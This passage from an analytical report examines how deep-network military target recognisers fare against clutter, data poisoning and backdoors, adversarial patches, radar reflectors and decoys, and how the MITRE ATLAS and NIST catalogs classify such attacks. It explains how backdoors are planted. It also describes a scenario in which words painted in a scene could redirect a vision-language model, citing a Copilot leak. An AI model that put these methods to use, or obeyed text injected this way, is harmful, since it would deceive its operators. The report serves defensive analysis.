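where $N$ is the set of regions and $v(S)$ is the network's score for the correct class when only the regions in $S$ are visible. In plain terms, the method adds the regions in every possible order and averages how much the score rises when region $i$ appears. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. The highest share belonged to ConvNeXt-Tiny, the largest network by number of weights, which also had the best test accuracy, 98.2%. A buyer who compared only the accuracy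 figures would have chosen the network that relied most on the field.

Li and colleagues then tested one possible cause of this reliance on clutter. In MSTAR, the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness differs between vehicle types but is almost the same in the training and test sets, so a network can use the ratio to identify the vehicle type. They rescaled the clutter to give every image a random ratio within the same narrow range. Clutter's contribution fell, which supports brightness as one cause. The networks with many weights still relied on clutter, probably because the rescaling preserved its texture.

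The problem persists in newer data. Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a set of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene, and a network reached 63.3% accuracy without the vehicle, against 2.5% for guessing. When he trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones, accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. Masking the background in both training and testing raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. Most of the loss remained, but the mask left an 80-pixel-wide square around each vehicle, and the typical vehicle's box was only 45 pixels wide. Some of the misleading ground therefore survived, and the experiment does not show how much of the remaining loss it caused.

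Shaya tested SARATR-X, a large model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. When the vehicle was removed from the images, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than a network pretrained on photographs, although the two scored about the same on complete images. This result was less expected, since developers might hope that pretraining on many radar images would teach a model to concentrate on vehicles. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in missing parts of radar images may have made the model good at terrain texture, but he has not tested this.

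The older record partly anticipated this weakness. Every statistical recogniser assumes that a target's background resembles the training terrain, and the 2004 warning referred specifically to the benchmark. Older template matchers also had some protection, since Lincoln Laboratory's program subtracted the average clutter level and compared only the pixels in a window around the target. Deep networks are much better at finding background cues unaided. An opponent may be able to exploit this without knowing the weights, by moving a vehicle from grass to a factory yard. An opponent who has a network can go further, and the 2026 warping attack allows larger distortions in the background to take advantage of this weakness.

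### Poisoned data and borrowed models

Data poisoning is an attack on the training set. An attacker may change labels to lower overall accuracy, or plant a backdoor, which makes the network err only when a particular trigger appears in the input. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) gave an early definition of a backdoor attack, using the example of a face recognition system that identifies chosen inputs as a company's chief executive.

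To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them the label that the network should output. Training then makes the trigger strong evidence for that label. The share of poisoned images is the poisoning ratio,

$$\alpha = \frac{|D_p|}{|D_b| + |D_p|},$$

where $D_p$ is the set of poisoned images and $D_b$ the set of clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) sets two goals for the attacker: the trigger must work reliably, and the network must perform normally without it. The second goal is what defeats ordinary testing. If an attacker added 27 poisoned images to the 2,747 in the standard MSTAR training set, the ratio would be about 1%. None of the 2,425 standard test images would contain the trigger, so the accuracy score would reveal nothing.

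Researchers have demonstrated backdoors in networks that classify road signs and satellite images. Smith and Ingram reproduce an example in which a yellow square on a stop sign makes a network read it as a speed limit sign. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes poisoned satellite images of land use, including a version that makes the poisoning invisible by filtering fine detail out of the trigger image. It also describes a real sticker that made a compromised network read a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit. These cases show that the method works on overhead images and that a physical object can serve as the trigger, but not that anyone has planted a backdoor in a military recogniser.

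The attacker's main obstacle is getting access, which is easier when developers depend on outside suppliers. *DeBackdoor* (2025) lists the usual routes as online repositories, purchased datasets and companies that train models for others. Radar developers have a particular reason to use pretrained models, because labelled military images are scarce and expensive. Li and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 55% accuracy on MSTAR when trained from scratch and 98% when first trained on photographs.

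An attacker can also modify the weights without altering any data. Some backdoors stay inactive until a developer compresses the model to run on small hardware, such as a processor on a drone, so tests of the original model would miss them. Smith and Ingram cite research that produced such backdoors in object detectors and language models.

The same review reports that security researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, in early 2024, and were still finding them in early 2025. Those files contained ordinary malware that ran when someone loaded them. They are evidence that attackers use this supply route, but not that they use it to plant backdoors. Digital signatures, which Smith and Ingram recommend, confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but they would not detect a backdoor that was present before publication.

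Corrupting an old template library is only a weak parallel to corrupting a network's training data. An opponent could in principle have corrupted a library, for instance by letting the other side's radars image a vehicle with false fittings. The damage would have been limited to that vehicle and those viewing angles, and an analyst could have compared each of Lincoln Laboratory's 72 templates with a photograph. A network spreads what it learns from each image across all its weights, so no single stored item corresponds to the false data.

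### Naming objects it has never learned

A standard network converts its raw scores $z_i$, one for each class, into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes in the training set. If three classes receive scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of 94%. An unfamiliar object that scores −6, −9 and −10 also gets 94% for the first class, because only the differences between scores matter. A template matcher with a limit on its error can reject an object that matches every template badly.

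Shaya's experiment with incomplete training libraries shows how this can matter in practice. He trained networks on 40 vehicle types, using images of 30 types from two radar angles and images of the other ten from only one. He then tested those ten at the angle missing from their training images. With a 45° gap between the angles, the networks were right 9% of the time. The figure was 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle, so adding those images for 30 types made the networks worse at recognizing the other ten.

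The networks assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten types to one of the 30 better-covered types, compared with 75% for uniform guessing. They had apparently learned to associate the look of the steeper angle with the types they were trained on at that angle. Their accuracy on the better-covered types was 69%, so an operator could easily have trusted them. With a 15° gap the effect nearly vanished, at 68.6% against 71.0%.

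Shaya calls these answers confident, but he measured which label the network chose, not the probability it gave. In adversarial tests by Peng and colleagues, AConvNet gave the wrong label an average probability of 91% when three scatterers fooled it. That average is high partly because the attack program kept working until the correct label had a probability below 10%. Even so, a rule that accepts only confident answers would let most of these errors through.

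Shaya proposes a check that does not depend on the network. The radar's angle is always known, so the system can compare it with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The check helps with vehicles that the library covers poorly, but not with vehicles missing from it.

Research before deep learning documented this weakness more fully than any other in this section. Lincoln Laboratory's 1997 test and Dougherty's 2005 study both reported how often recognisers mistook trucks and other non-target vehicles for targets. Lincoln's testers could count such errors because their classifier could label a vehicle "unknown". A standard deep network has no such option unless its designers add one, and the usual MSTAR test gives them little reason to, because every vehicle in it belongs to a known type.

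### Words in the scene

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. Researchers have begun to build them for radar images, including the question-answering model for MSTAR. In Shaya's early tests, features from two such models, used without further training, were much worse at recognising MSTAR vehicles than specially trained networks. Vision-language models are attractive because analysts can ask them questions that the designers did not anticipate.

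That flexibility creates a weakness that earlier recognisers did not have. A vision-language model follows written requests and may not separate the operator's request from words in the image. Large letters on a roof could then act as an instruction, for example to leave the vehicles beside the building out of the report.

The best support for this concern comes from office software. Smith and Ingram describe a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an AI assistant, through which documents it consulted could make it leak data. Text in a photographed scene would reach a model through a camera instead of a document, so it is an inference that the same failure would occur. The harm would also depend on what the model can do. A model that drafts a summary for an analyst can mislead them, while one that can also run commands or direct other systems can do much more harm. Smith and Ingram therefore recommend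 limiting automation in systems built around language models.

Camouflage and false markings have long deceived observers about what an object is. They could not change the task of a template matcher, which could perform only one, so the older record offers no real precedent for this weakness. The weakness also depends on the sensor, because a camera can record painted words but paint hardly shows in a radar image. At 0.3 m resolution, a letter seven cells high would be about 2 m tall, and its strokes would have to reflect radar differently from the surface behind them.

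## Old countermeasures against deep networks

In January 2022, *Defense Systems Digest* (2022), a bulletin from the Pentagon information service DSIAC, featured a question from a developer of learned target recognisers. The developer wanted these to be robust and saw a need for new ways to hide from an enemy's recognisers. Both aims depend on whether the nets, reflectors and dummies that armies already own can defeat a deep network, and whether attacks optimised against the network work better.

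### Old and new methods on the same radar images

Researchers have run both deep networks and other methods on the MSTAR images, and Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf collected the scores published up to 2020. The strongest rival to networks was sparse representation, a descendant of template matching. Instead of finding the single stored image closest to the test image $y$, the program rebuilds $y$ as a weighted sum of a few stored images:

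$$\hat{a} = \arg\min_a \|y - Xa\|^2 + \gamma\|a\|_1$$

The columns of $X$ are the stored images, $a$ holds their weights, and the penalty $\gamma$ pushes most weights to zero. The program then rebuilds $y$ using one vehicle type's images at a time and chooses the type with the smallest error.

Networks beat sparse representation by about four percentage points in the version of the ten-vehicle test that includes several individual BMP-2s and T-72s, and by 0.7 points in the version with only one individual of each type. Small gaps on this test mean little, because the developers cropped the images differently, which gave their programs different amounts of the background that helps identify the vehicle.

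Networks lost their lead when the radar looked down more steeply than in training. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list 18 methods that learned three vehicle types from images taken at 17°. At 30°, all but one scored above 91%. At 45°, those 17 scored between 69% and 92%, with a sparse method scoring highest. Guessing would score 33%. A network by Lv and Liu, trained partly on images generated from a scattering model, scored 98.6% at 30° and 74.5% at 45°. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf think sparse methods did well because they smooth the image, which removes details that change with angle. The same smoothing makes it harder to tell versions of one vehicle apart, and a network did best at that task.

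*New SAR target recognition based on YOLO and very deep multi-canonical correlation* (2021) sets older methods beside two kinds of network on three tests:

| Method | Mixed targets | Versions of the T-72 | Radar at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes | 90% | 78.5% | 81% |
| Conditional Gaussian model, a likelihood method | 97% | 77.3% | 80% |
| Early deep network | 84.7% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
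| Deep network combined with a support vector machine | 99.5% | 95.8% | 96.6% |

Most of these figures come from the original papers, so the test conditions may differ in detail. The early network was no more robust than the methods it was meant to replace, and the large gains came with a later design. A buyer therefore can't assume that a recogniser will work on a new angle or an altered vehicle just because it is a deep network.

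These comparisons hardly test decoys. The MSTAR collection includes a decoy object, but according to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, most researchers leave it out. In their tests, a program that identified every decoy as a tank would score no lower for it.

### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022), is the most thorough public study of whether optimised attacks would help an army hide. In its scenario, one side searches for a valuable object with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Software scans all three, and people check what it reports. The other side can hide the object or use decoys to overwhelm the people checking. The study covers only hiding and leaves decoys for future work, because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference.

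They first measured how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small network to sort tiny colour photographs into ten classes, which it did with 73% accuracy, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method:

| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The network's weights | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
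| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy made little difference in this experiment, since even the least informed attacker left the network almost useless. But on MSTAR, Peng and colleagues found that attacks made with the same method for one network almost never worked on another, though they allowed only tiny changes to each pixel. How well secrecy protects a military network therefore depends on the images and the size of the change. RAND advised the Pentagon to repeat the measurement on its own models.

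In the field trial, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler through scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They then ran three detectors on the video, each trained on a different set of overhead images. The team optimised the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, which is the best case for an attacker.

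When the researchers added the patches digitally to the detectors' own images, detection fell almost to zero. The patches worked on the real Jeep only at low altitude, because above roughly 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. At 100 feet, they could make a detector split the Jeep into two objects. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an opponent would need patches at least the size of a football field to defeat distant surveillance, which is too large for anything that moves.

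That conclusion needs a qualification, because the number of pixels across an object depends on the lens as well as the distance. An object of length $L$ at distance $R$ spans

$$n = \frac{L}{R\beta}$$

pixels, where $\beta$ is the angle that one pixel covers. With a $\beta$ of 0.7 milliradians, plausible for a small drone's camera, a Jeep 4.2 m long spans about 200 pixels at 100 feet and 50 at 400 feet. At 25,000 feet it would span less than one, so that camera couldn't see the Jeep at all. A surveillance aircraft carries a much longer lens, and the lens enlarges the patch as much as it enlarges the Jeep. A patch a quarter as long as the vehicle spans a quarter as many pixels at every distance.

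The Jeep trial therefore supports a narrower claim, that detectors could still find the vehicle when it was too small in the image for the patch to work. This means a defender gains by training detectors on small, coarse images, which RAND recommends along with running several detectors at different scales. The trial's detectors used Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, and two of them had not been trained on desert scenes, so the height at which a patch stops working could be quite different for a newer system.

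### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argued that even a nearly perfect patch would fail against video. They assumed that a patch works in 99% of frames and that the camera records 30 frames a second. The average wait for a correct detection is then

$$t = \frac{1}{f(1-s)} = \frac{1}{30 \times 0.01} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds},$$

where $f$ is the frame rate and $s$ the share of frames in which the patch works. They thought this enough for good software to track the vehicle. A note in the study gives the condition that the errors in different frames are unrelated.

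Successive frames are nearly identical. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 33 cm between frames, about four pixels in the 400-foot example, and the light and viewing angle hardly change. A patch that fools the detector in one frame will therefore probably fool it in the next. If the outcome can change only once every $\tau$ seconds, the average wait for a detection becomes $\tau/(1-s)$, which is 100 seconds if $\tau$ is one second and about 17 minutes if it is ten.

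A single detection also has to be distinguished from false alarms. A simple tracker that requires three detections in a row would take about nine hours on average to get them, even if the frames were independent. Real performance lies somewhere between these cases, and RAND did not measure it, because the 99% figure was an assumption, not a result from the Jeep.

### Reflectors on radar images

RAND tested radar corner reflectors in simulation. It trained a network to detect vehicles and identify their types, using a public dataset of MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes. It then computed the echo of a reflector one foot wide and added it to the images. RAND scored the network by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector draws boxes in the right places with the right labels and falls when it makes false detections. A perfect detector scores 100%.

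| Test images | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

The fall from 57% to 32% came from one of the oldest radar countermeasures, placed on the target with no further optimisation. Lemeire and colleagues' four reflectors did much more damage when a program chose their positions, but they were tested on a classifier that only had to name a vehicle in the middle of the image, so the two results can't be ranked fairly. RAND's reflectors were scattered at random across a large scene, mostly far from any vehicle. RAND's results show that a reflector has to be near the target to hide it.

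The random reflectors also provide some evidence about decoys, although the study did not set out to test them. If the network had confidently mistaken bare reflectors for vehicles, the false detections would have lowered its score. The score did not change, which suggests that a lone reflector is a poor decoy against a network that has learned the pattern of a whole vehicle. The study did not test decoys with several bright points.

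Zhang and colleagues called reflectors a poor choice for hiding something, because retraining cancels the effect and a bright spot attracts attention, so the searcher may send a camera. Lemeire and colleagues argue that an attacker has less need for subtlety, because people find radar images hard to read and rely on software. How much visibility matters probably depends on the setting, since a reflector is conspicuous in an empty desert but less so in a town full of metal corners.

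The retraining result is also limited, because the network was retrained and tested on the same arrangement, with one reflector of one size at the centre of the vehicle. An opponent could move the reflector or add a second one, and Peng and colleagues found that training against one attack did not protect a network from others. RAND also computed the reflector's echo for a Ku-band radar, but the vehicles were recorded with an X-band radar, which has a longer wavelength. A reflector of a given size looks brighter at a shorter wavelength, so the simulation probably made the echo too strong.

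### Crude methods and calculated ones

RAND directly compared simple and optimised methods only for sound. A program correctly identified the speaker in 82% of Mandarin voice clips. An optimised attack, which adds static too faint to notice, cut this to 70%. Ordinary static cut it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate, which loses some sound quality, cut it to 32%. The comparison favours the simple methods because the optimised attack was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech, not ones that identify speakers. But the optimised attack also failed when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, because background noise spoiled it.

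The crude methods had one disadvantage, because a simple statistical analysis could easily pick out the altered recordings, while the optimised ones blended in with normal speech. A defender who notices the alteration can respond. Camouflage has a similar weakness, since an analyst who recognises a net still knows that something is under it.

The clearest success for the old methods comes from a trial in which a squad of US Marines tried to get past DARPA software built to detect approaching people. According to CNAS's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, they found within a day that they could hide behind a tree or under a box. They had no access to the model and calculated nothing, but they no longer looked like the people it had learned to recognise. A human guard would presumably have noticed a moving box, so the trial also shows an error peculiar to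 the software. The trial tested one detector against one group of Marines, and the targets were people, not vehicles.

### Camouflage tests since 2022

Later experiments with printed patterns worked better for attackers than the Jeep trial did. *RAUCA* (2024) tested five optimised vehicle camouflages in photographs taken in different light and in simulated fog. All but one fooled the detector more often in the photographs than in the simulation. Such attacks therefore do not always weaken outside simulation, though the researchers attribute the result to camera positions that happened to suit the attack.

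A follow-up, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), shows how much closer the camera is in such tests than in RAND's. The researchers stuck printed patterns on 1:12 models of an Audi and took 4,032 pictures of seven cars with a phone from 5 and 10 cm away, equivalent to 0.6 and 1.2 m for a full-sized car. The camera could resolve every detail of the print at those distances, whereas RAND's patches stopped working beyond about 30 m. The two results are compatible because they come from very different distances.

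Other teams have tested camouflage on even smaller cars. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) reports tests on a 1:24 model, using patterns from an office printer and 100 photographs of each pattern. The older patterns had little effect on Faster R-CNN, the detector design RAND had used. The new one lowered its average precision to 0.529, where 1 is perfect, so the detector still found the car much of the time. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also used 1:24 models for its real-world test.

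Two papers from 2026 address problems that matter more in the field. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* limits its patterns to colours that real inks can produce, for cameras looking almost straight down. *VFACamou* describes a clothing pattern that hides a person from drones. Its designers criticise earlier patterns as easy for people to spot, and report that theirs lowers detection rates on eight detectors while looking natural in its surroundings. Optimised camouflage is now taking on the main requirement of old camouflage, which was to blend in. IQT, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, considered another weakness of bold patterns in *The promises and perils of adversarial camouflage*, which is that software might be trained to find the patches themselves. A patch would then mark the aircraft it was meant to hide.

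### Tyres on bombers

The best-known recent countermeasure against machine recognition is laying tyres on parked aircraft, which costs almost nothing. Russia began doing this in 2023 with bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Satellite images in The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* show tyres on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 aircraft. By October 2024 Russia was also doing this at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, where DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of some Tu-95MS bombers.

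It is uncertain which recogniser the tyres were meant to defeat. The War Zone noted that they appeared just after Ukraine announced a land-attack version of its Neptune missile. Ukraine had also received the British Storm Shadow and its French twin, which both use an infrared image to find the target at the end of their flight. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* describes such seekers as comparing the image with a stored library, which is closer to template matching than to a deep network. Tyres could plausibly disrupt the match, since rubber holds heat differently from a thin metal wing and breaks up the outline. DroneXL instead describes the tyres as a defence against the computer vision of attack drones, which may well use learned networks.

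The official statement usually cited on Russia's tyre-covered aircraft came from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a public discussion in September 2024. The War Zone reported her remark as confirmation of why Russia used the tyres, but the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, supports a weaker claim. Moore said that if you put tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called it the classic unclassified example, but in that passage she named neither Russia nor any missile, and gave no test results. Her remark is good evidence that US officials knew of a weakness in vision models, but weak evidence about what Russian commanders intended or whether the tyres saved any aircraft.

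Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at its air bases and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. According to The War Zone, these were most likely meant to draw imaging seekers away from the real targets. A painted silhouette could only match a target's outline as seen from above. It has no height and casts no shadow, so radar or an oblique camera view would expose it.

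In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked several bomber bases. *Museum bombers reportedly helped Ukraine strike Russian air bases*, from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, lists three Tu-95MS and two Tu-22M3 bombers damaged at the Belaya base alone. Ukraine also claimed to have attacked Tu-160s, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no satellite or video evidence that any had been destroyed. These outcomes don't show how much the tyres helped. Judging that would require comparing covered and uncovered aircraft attacked by the same drones, and knowing whether software or a remote pilot chose the aim point.

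Preparing with museum aircraft would make sense whether the attacker is training a network or teaching a pilot where to aim. An attacker who can photograph a retired bomber from every side doesn't need pictures from an enemy base. Tyres placed on an operational aircraft make it look different from the one in the museum.

### Better sensors and faster retraining

Many officers and analysts expect these old countermeasures to lose their value. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, because an enemy's algorithms would discount it immediately. A decoy now has to copy the aircraft's signature and its daily routine. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) argues that massed precision weapons, cued by military and commercial sensors, make deception even harder. CSIS's *How Russia Is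 Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes Russian software that turns drone footage into targeting data in minutes instead of hours, which leaves a vehicle less time to move. The Russian military rates its own computer vision and sensor fusion at 6 to 9 on a nine-point readiness scale, where 9 means proven in use. These judgements and self-assessments show where armies are investing, but they don't measure how often any recogniser rejects decoys.

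Retraining has better support, since RAND's network recovered nearly all its lost accuracy. What matters in war is how soon the new version arrives. If an opponent changes the countermeasure every $T_c$ days, and the defender takes $T_n$ days to notice and $T_r$ days to retrain and deliver the update, the countermeasure works for a share

$$\min\left(1, \frac{T_n + T_r}{T_c}\right)$$

of the time. A defender who needs a week in total, against an opponent who changes monthly, is deceived for about a quarter of the time. One who needs six months never catches up. Moore described this problem at Central Command, where an enemy might start covering equipment with tarpaulins and a model might receive two updates a year. By the time it recognised aircraft with tyres, the enemy would have put something else on top. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's finding that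 Russian tactics in Ukraine change every week, and models have to keep up.

Central Command wanted to shorten the delay by letting the people who use the models retrain them. About 100 companies applied to take part in an experiment called Desert Sentry, and the command chose five. Each was to deliver a model that soldiers could retrain on newly labelled images without an engineer's help. Moore presented this as a hypothesis that might prove wrong. The experiment shows that the command took the delay seriously, but its results would be needed to show whether users can shorten it.

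The term $T_n$ favours hiding over decoys, because a decoy produces a report that someone can check and a hidden vehicle produces none. Zhang and colleagues point out that each exposed decoy becomes a training image. They describe the time needed to notice a missed vehicle as highly variable and dependent on luck and spot checks, while the software update itself might take hours. Retraining cannot separate a decoy from a real vehicle if both give the sensor the same data.

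Extra sensors can supply data that the first one lacks. RAND gives the example of a printed patch, which has no effect on radar. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the sensors. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each detect a vehicle 80% of the time, independently, and the system reports a target when at least two agree. The system finds about 90% of vehicles. If a net cuts the camera's rate to 10%, the system still finds 67%. If the crew also switches off its radio, the receiver detects nothing, so the camera and radar must both detect the vehicle, and the rate falls to 8%. A rule that accepts any single detection would still find 82%, but it would pass on every sensor's false alarms.

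Sensors can also fail together without an opponent's interference. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its label for the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times. Each change erased the record of where she had been, which left too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend systems that keep following an object when its label changes. Such systems would also help to follow a vehicle that the recogniser misnames because of a net or a reflector.

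Such a system suits a headquarters that receives data from many aircraft. A small attack drone often has a single camera and a few seconds to choose its target, so a countermeasure that defeats one sensor may be enough against it.

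## What AI attack catalogs record and what they leave out

Security teams that protect AI systems use shared lists of attacks. MITRE ATLAS, which the American non-profit research organisation MITRE started in 2020, is a public knowledge base of tactics and techniques used against AI systems. NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Someone planning tests for a target recogniser might use either one as a checklist. If decoys, nets and jammers appear in that checklist only in passing, the tests may not cover them.

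### What MITRE ATLAS contains

The July version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim, and by technique, the way of achieving it. Fourteen of its 16 tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of ordinary cyberattacks, such as gaining a foothold in a network or stealing data from it. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Model access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where its sensors collect data. Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model.

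Each technique has a maturity label. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Of the two higher labels, "Demonstrated" broadly corresponds to exercises on realistic systems and "Realized" to real incidents. Cunningham (2026), a researcher at MITRE, reports that the site now has a filter for these labels.

The labels record whether anyone has used a technique, not how well it works. In one incident that MITRE describes, the makers of fake login pages altered company logos by hand. The pages fooled the model that looked for imitated brands, but other parts of the detection system still flagged them.

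Two techniques in MITRE's catalog, Physical Environment Access and Physical Countermeasures, come close to the older countermeasures. Physical Environment Access means influencing a model through the place where its data is collected. MITRE presents it as a way to carry out modified versions of digital attacks, although armies hid vehicles from sensors long before digital attacks on images existed. Physical Countermeasures, added in March 2025, covers things an attacker makes or buys, such as patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers or light bulbs that disrupt a sensor. MITRE files it under acquiring infrastructure, beside web domains and rented cloud servers. MITRE labels both techniques "Demonstrated".

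In the third technique, Spamming AI System with Chaff Data, an attacker floods a system with inputs that raise the number of detections, and analysts waste time reviewing them. This is the main effect of a decoy, and the word "chaff" comes from radar. MITRE labels the technique only "Feasible", and anyone who filters the site for "Realized" techniques will see none of the three.

### The face recognition exercise and the other cases

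MITRE's example of a physical attack is an exercise in which its own red team, a group that plays the attacker, took on a commercial face identification service. The team worked in ten steps:

1. It gathered information about the model.
2. It got into the service through a valid account.
3. It connected to the interface through which customers send images.
4. It sent queries to find out which people the service could identify.
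5. It collected similar data from public sources.
6. It trained a substitute model on that data.
7. It optimised a visual pattern against the substitute.
8. It printed the pattern.
9. It placed the print where the camera would record it.
10. It got the service to make the particular misidentification it wanted.

In step 7 the team used expectation over transformation, which optimizes an attack to work on average across changes such as viewing angle. Lemeire and colleagues similarly chose reflector positions that worked from many directions. MITRE gives no success rate, distance or lighting for the exercise, so its account shows that such an attack can work but not under what conditions.

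Seven of the attack's ten steps came before anyone printed anything, and three of those seven relied on an account with the service. An army has no such account with an enemy's radar, and the Marines who hid under a cardboard box took none of the seven steps.

Few of MITRE's other cases involve sensors. The collection had 33 case studies in September 2025 and at least 67 by July 2026, and 30 of the 34 newest concern language models, other generative services or AI agents. In three of the 67, an attacker changed what a camera recorded: the face exercise, a fraud involving wigs, and an experiment in which researchers modified phone apps so that an object in front of the camera would trigger a chosen output. Three more involve faked or hijacked face imagery. In one, two people in China used a hijacked camera feed to get past a tax office's face check and collected $77 million through false invoices.

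None of the 67 cases involves an attack on a military sensor. The closest is LAMEHUG, malware that targeted Ukraine's security and defence sector, which Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025. It uses a language model to write commands for the computers it infects.

The wig fraud also shows how filing decisions affect the labels. A man collected at least $3.4 million in California unemployment payments by putting photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wearing the same wig in the selfies that the identity check required. MITRE filed the crime under Evade AI Model, which it labels "Realized", but not under Physical Countermeasures or Physical Environment Access. Doing so would presumably have raised those two techniques above "Demonstrated". MITRE may have had a good reason not to, since the software correctly matched the man to a picture of himself and the fraud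 depended largely on the forged licences.

### How NIST defines evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of NIST AI 100-2, treats predictive and generative models separately and divides attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. In evasion, the attacker produces adversarial examples. It defines these as samples whose classification the attacker can change to any chosen class, often with a minimal change, and describes them as similar to the originals by some measure of distance.

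An early method that they describe, from Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, expresses the idea as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) = t$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the change to it, $f$ the classifier and $t$ the class the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label.

An army choosing camouflage has a different problem, which one could write as

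$$\min_{u}\ c(u) \quad \text{such that} \quad P(\text{detected} \mid u, v) \le p \ \text{ for most } v.$$

Here $c(u)$ is the money and crew time that the countermeasure $u$ requires, $v$ stands for the range, angle, weather and sensor, and $p$ is the risk the army will accept. The size of the change to the image doesn't matter, so a net may replace every pixel of a vehicle. A decoy also fits the NIST definition awkwardly, because the army has put a new object in the field and hasn't altered an image.

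Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker may have:

- control of some of the training data;
- control of the model's parameters;
- control of the testing data, meaning the inputs to the finished model;
- control over the labels of training samples, which some attacks do without;
- control of the source code;
- query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see the answers.

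The catalogs do not list control of the scene or the sensor separately, so a camouflage net or a jammer has to count as control of the testing data. This overstates what the opponent can do, because someone in the field can change pixels only through materials, heat and radio waves, while someone with the image file can set each pixel to any value.

Vassilev and colleagues recognise this kind of limit in cybersecurity. Altered malware still has to run, and they cite two studies which found that attack methods developed for continuous data, such as images, produce examples that could not exist as real network traffic. Lemeire and colleagues made the same objection to radar attacks, pointing out that a program could place a reflector in a vehicle's shadow. But Vassilev and colleagues mention SAR and infrared only in a parenthesis, as further types of image, and write that their classification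 does not depend on the type of data. That claim is misleading for the scenes that radars record, although it is correct for image files.

The catalogs also leave a gap in how they treat attackers without inside knowledge. They define a black-box attacker as one with minimal, and sometimes no, knowledge of the system. The methods they describe for such attackers still need either a substitute model or the real model's outputs, typically for fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to a cloud service. But if an enemy radar aircraft passed over twice a day, it would take more than 16 months to collect 1,000 images, and the enemy would not share its system's outputs.

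### A history that starts with learning theory

Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest known evasion attacks to 1988, citing work by Kearns and Li on the theory of learning. That work was about learning from examples that an adversary had corrupted, so it is arguably closer to poisoning. The next examples Vassilev and colleagues give are attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters, starting in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct adversarial examples.

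Lincoln Laboratory published its test of a target recogniser against vehicles under radar nets in 1993, eleven years before the spam filter work. The recogniser learned both its templates and its test for rejecting clutter from example images, so it was a simple trained classifier. Its omission is more likely due to the two fields' different journals and vocabularies than to doubt about whether it was machine learning.

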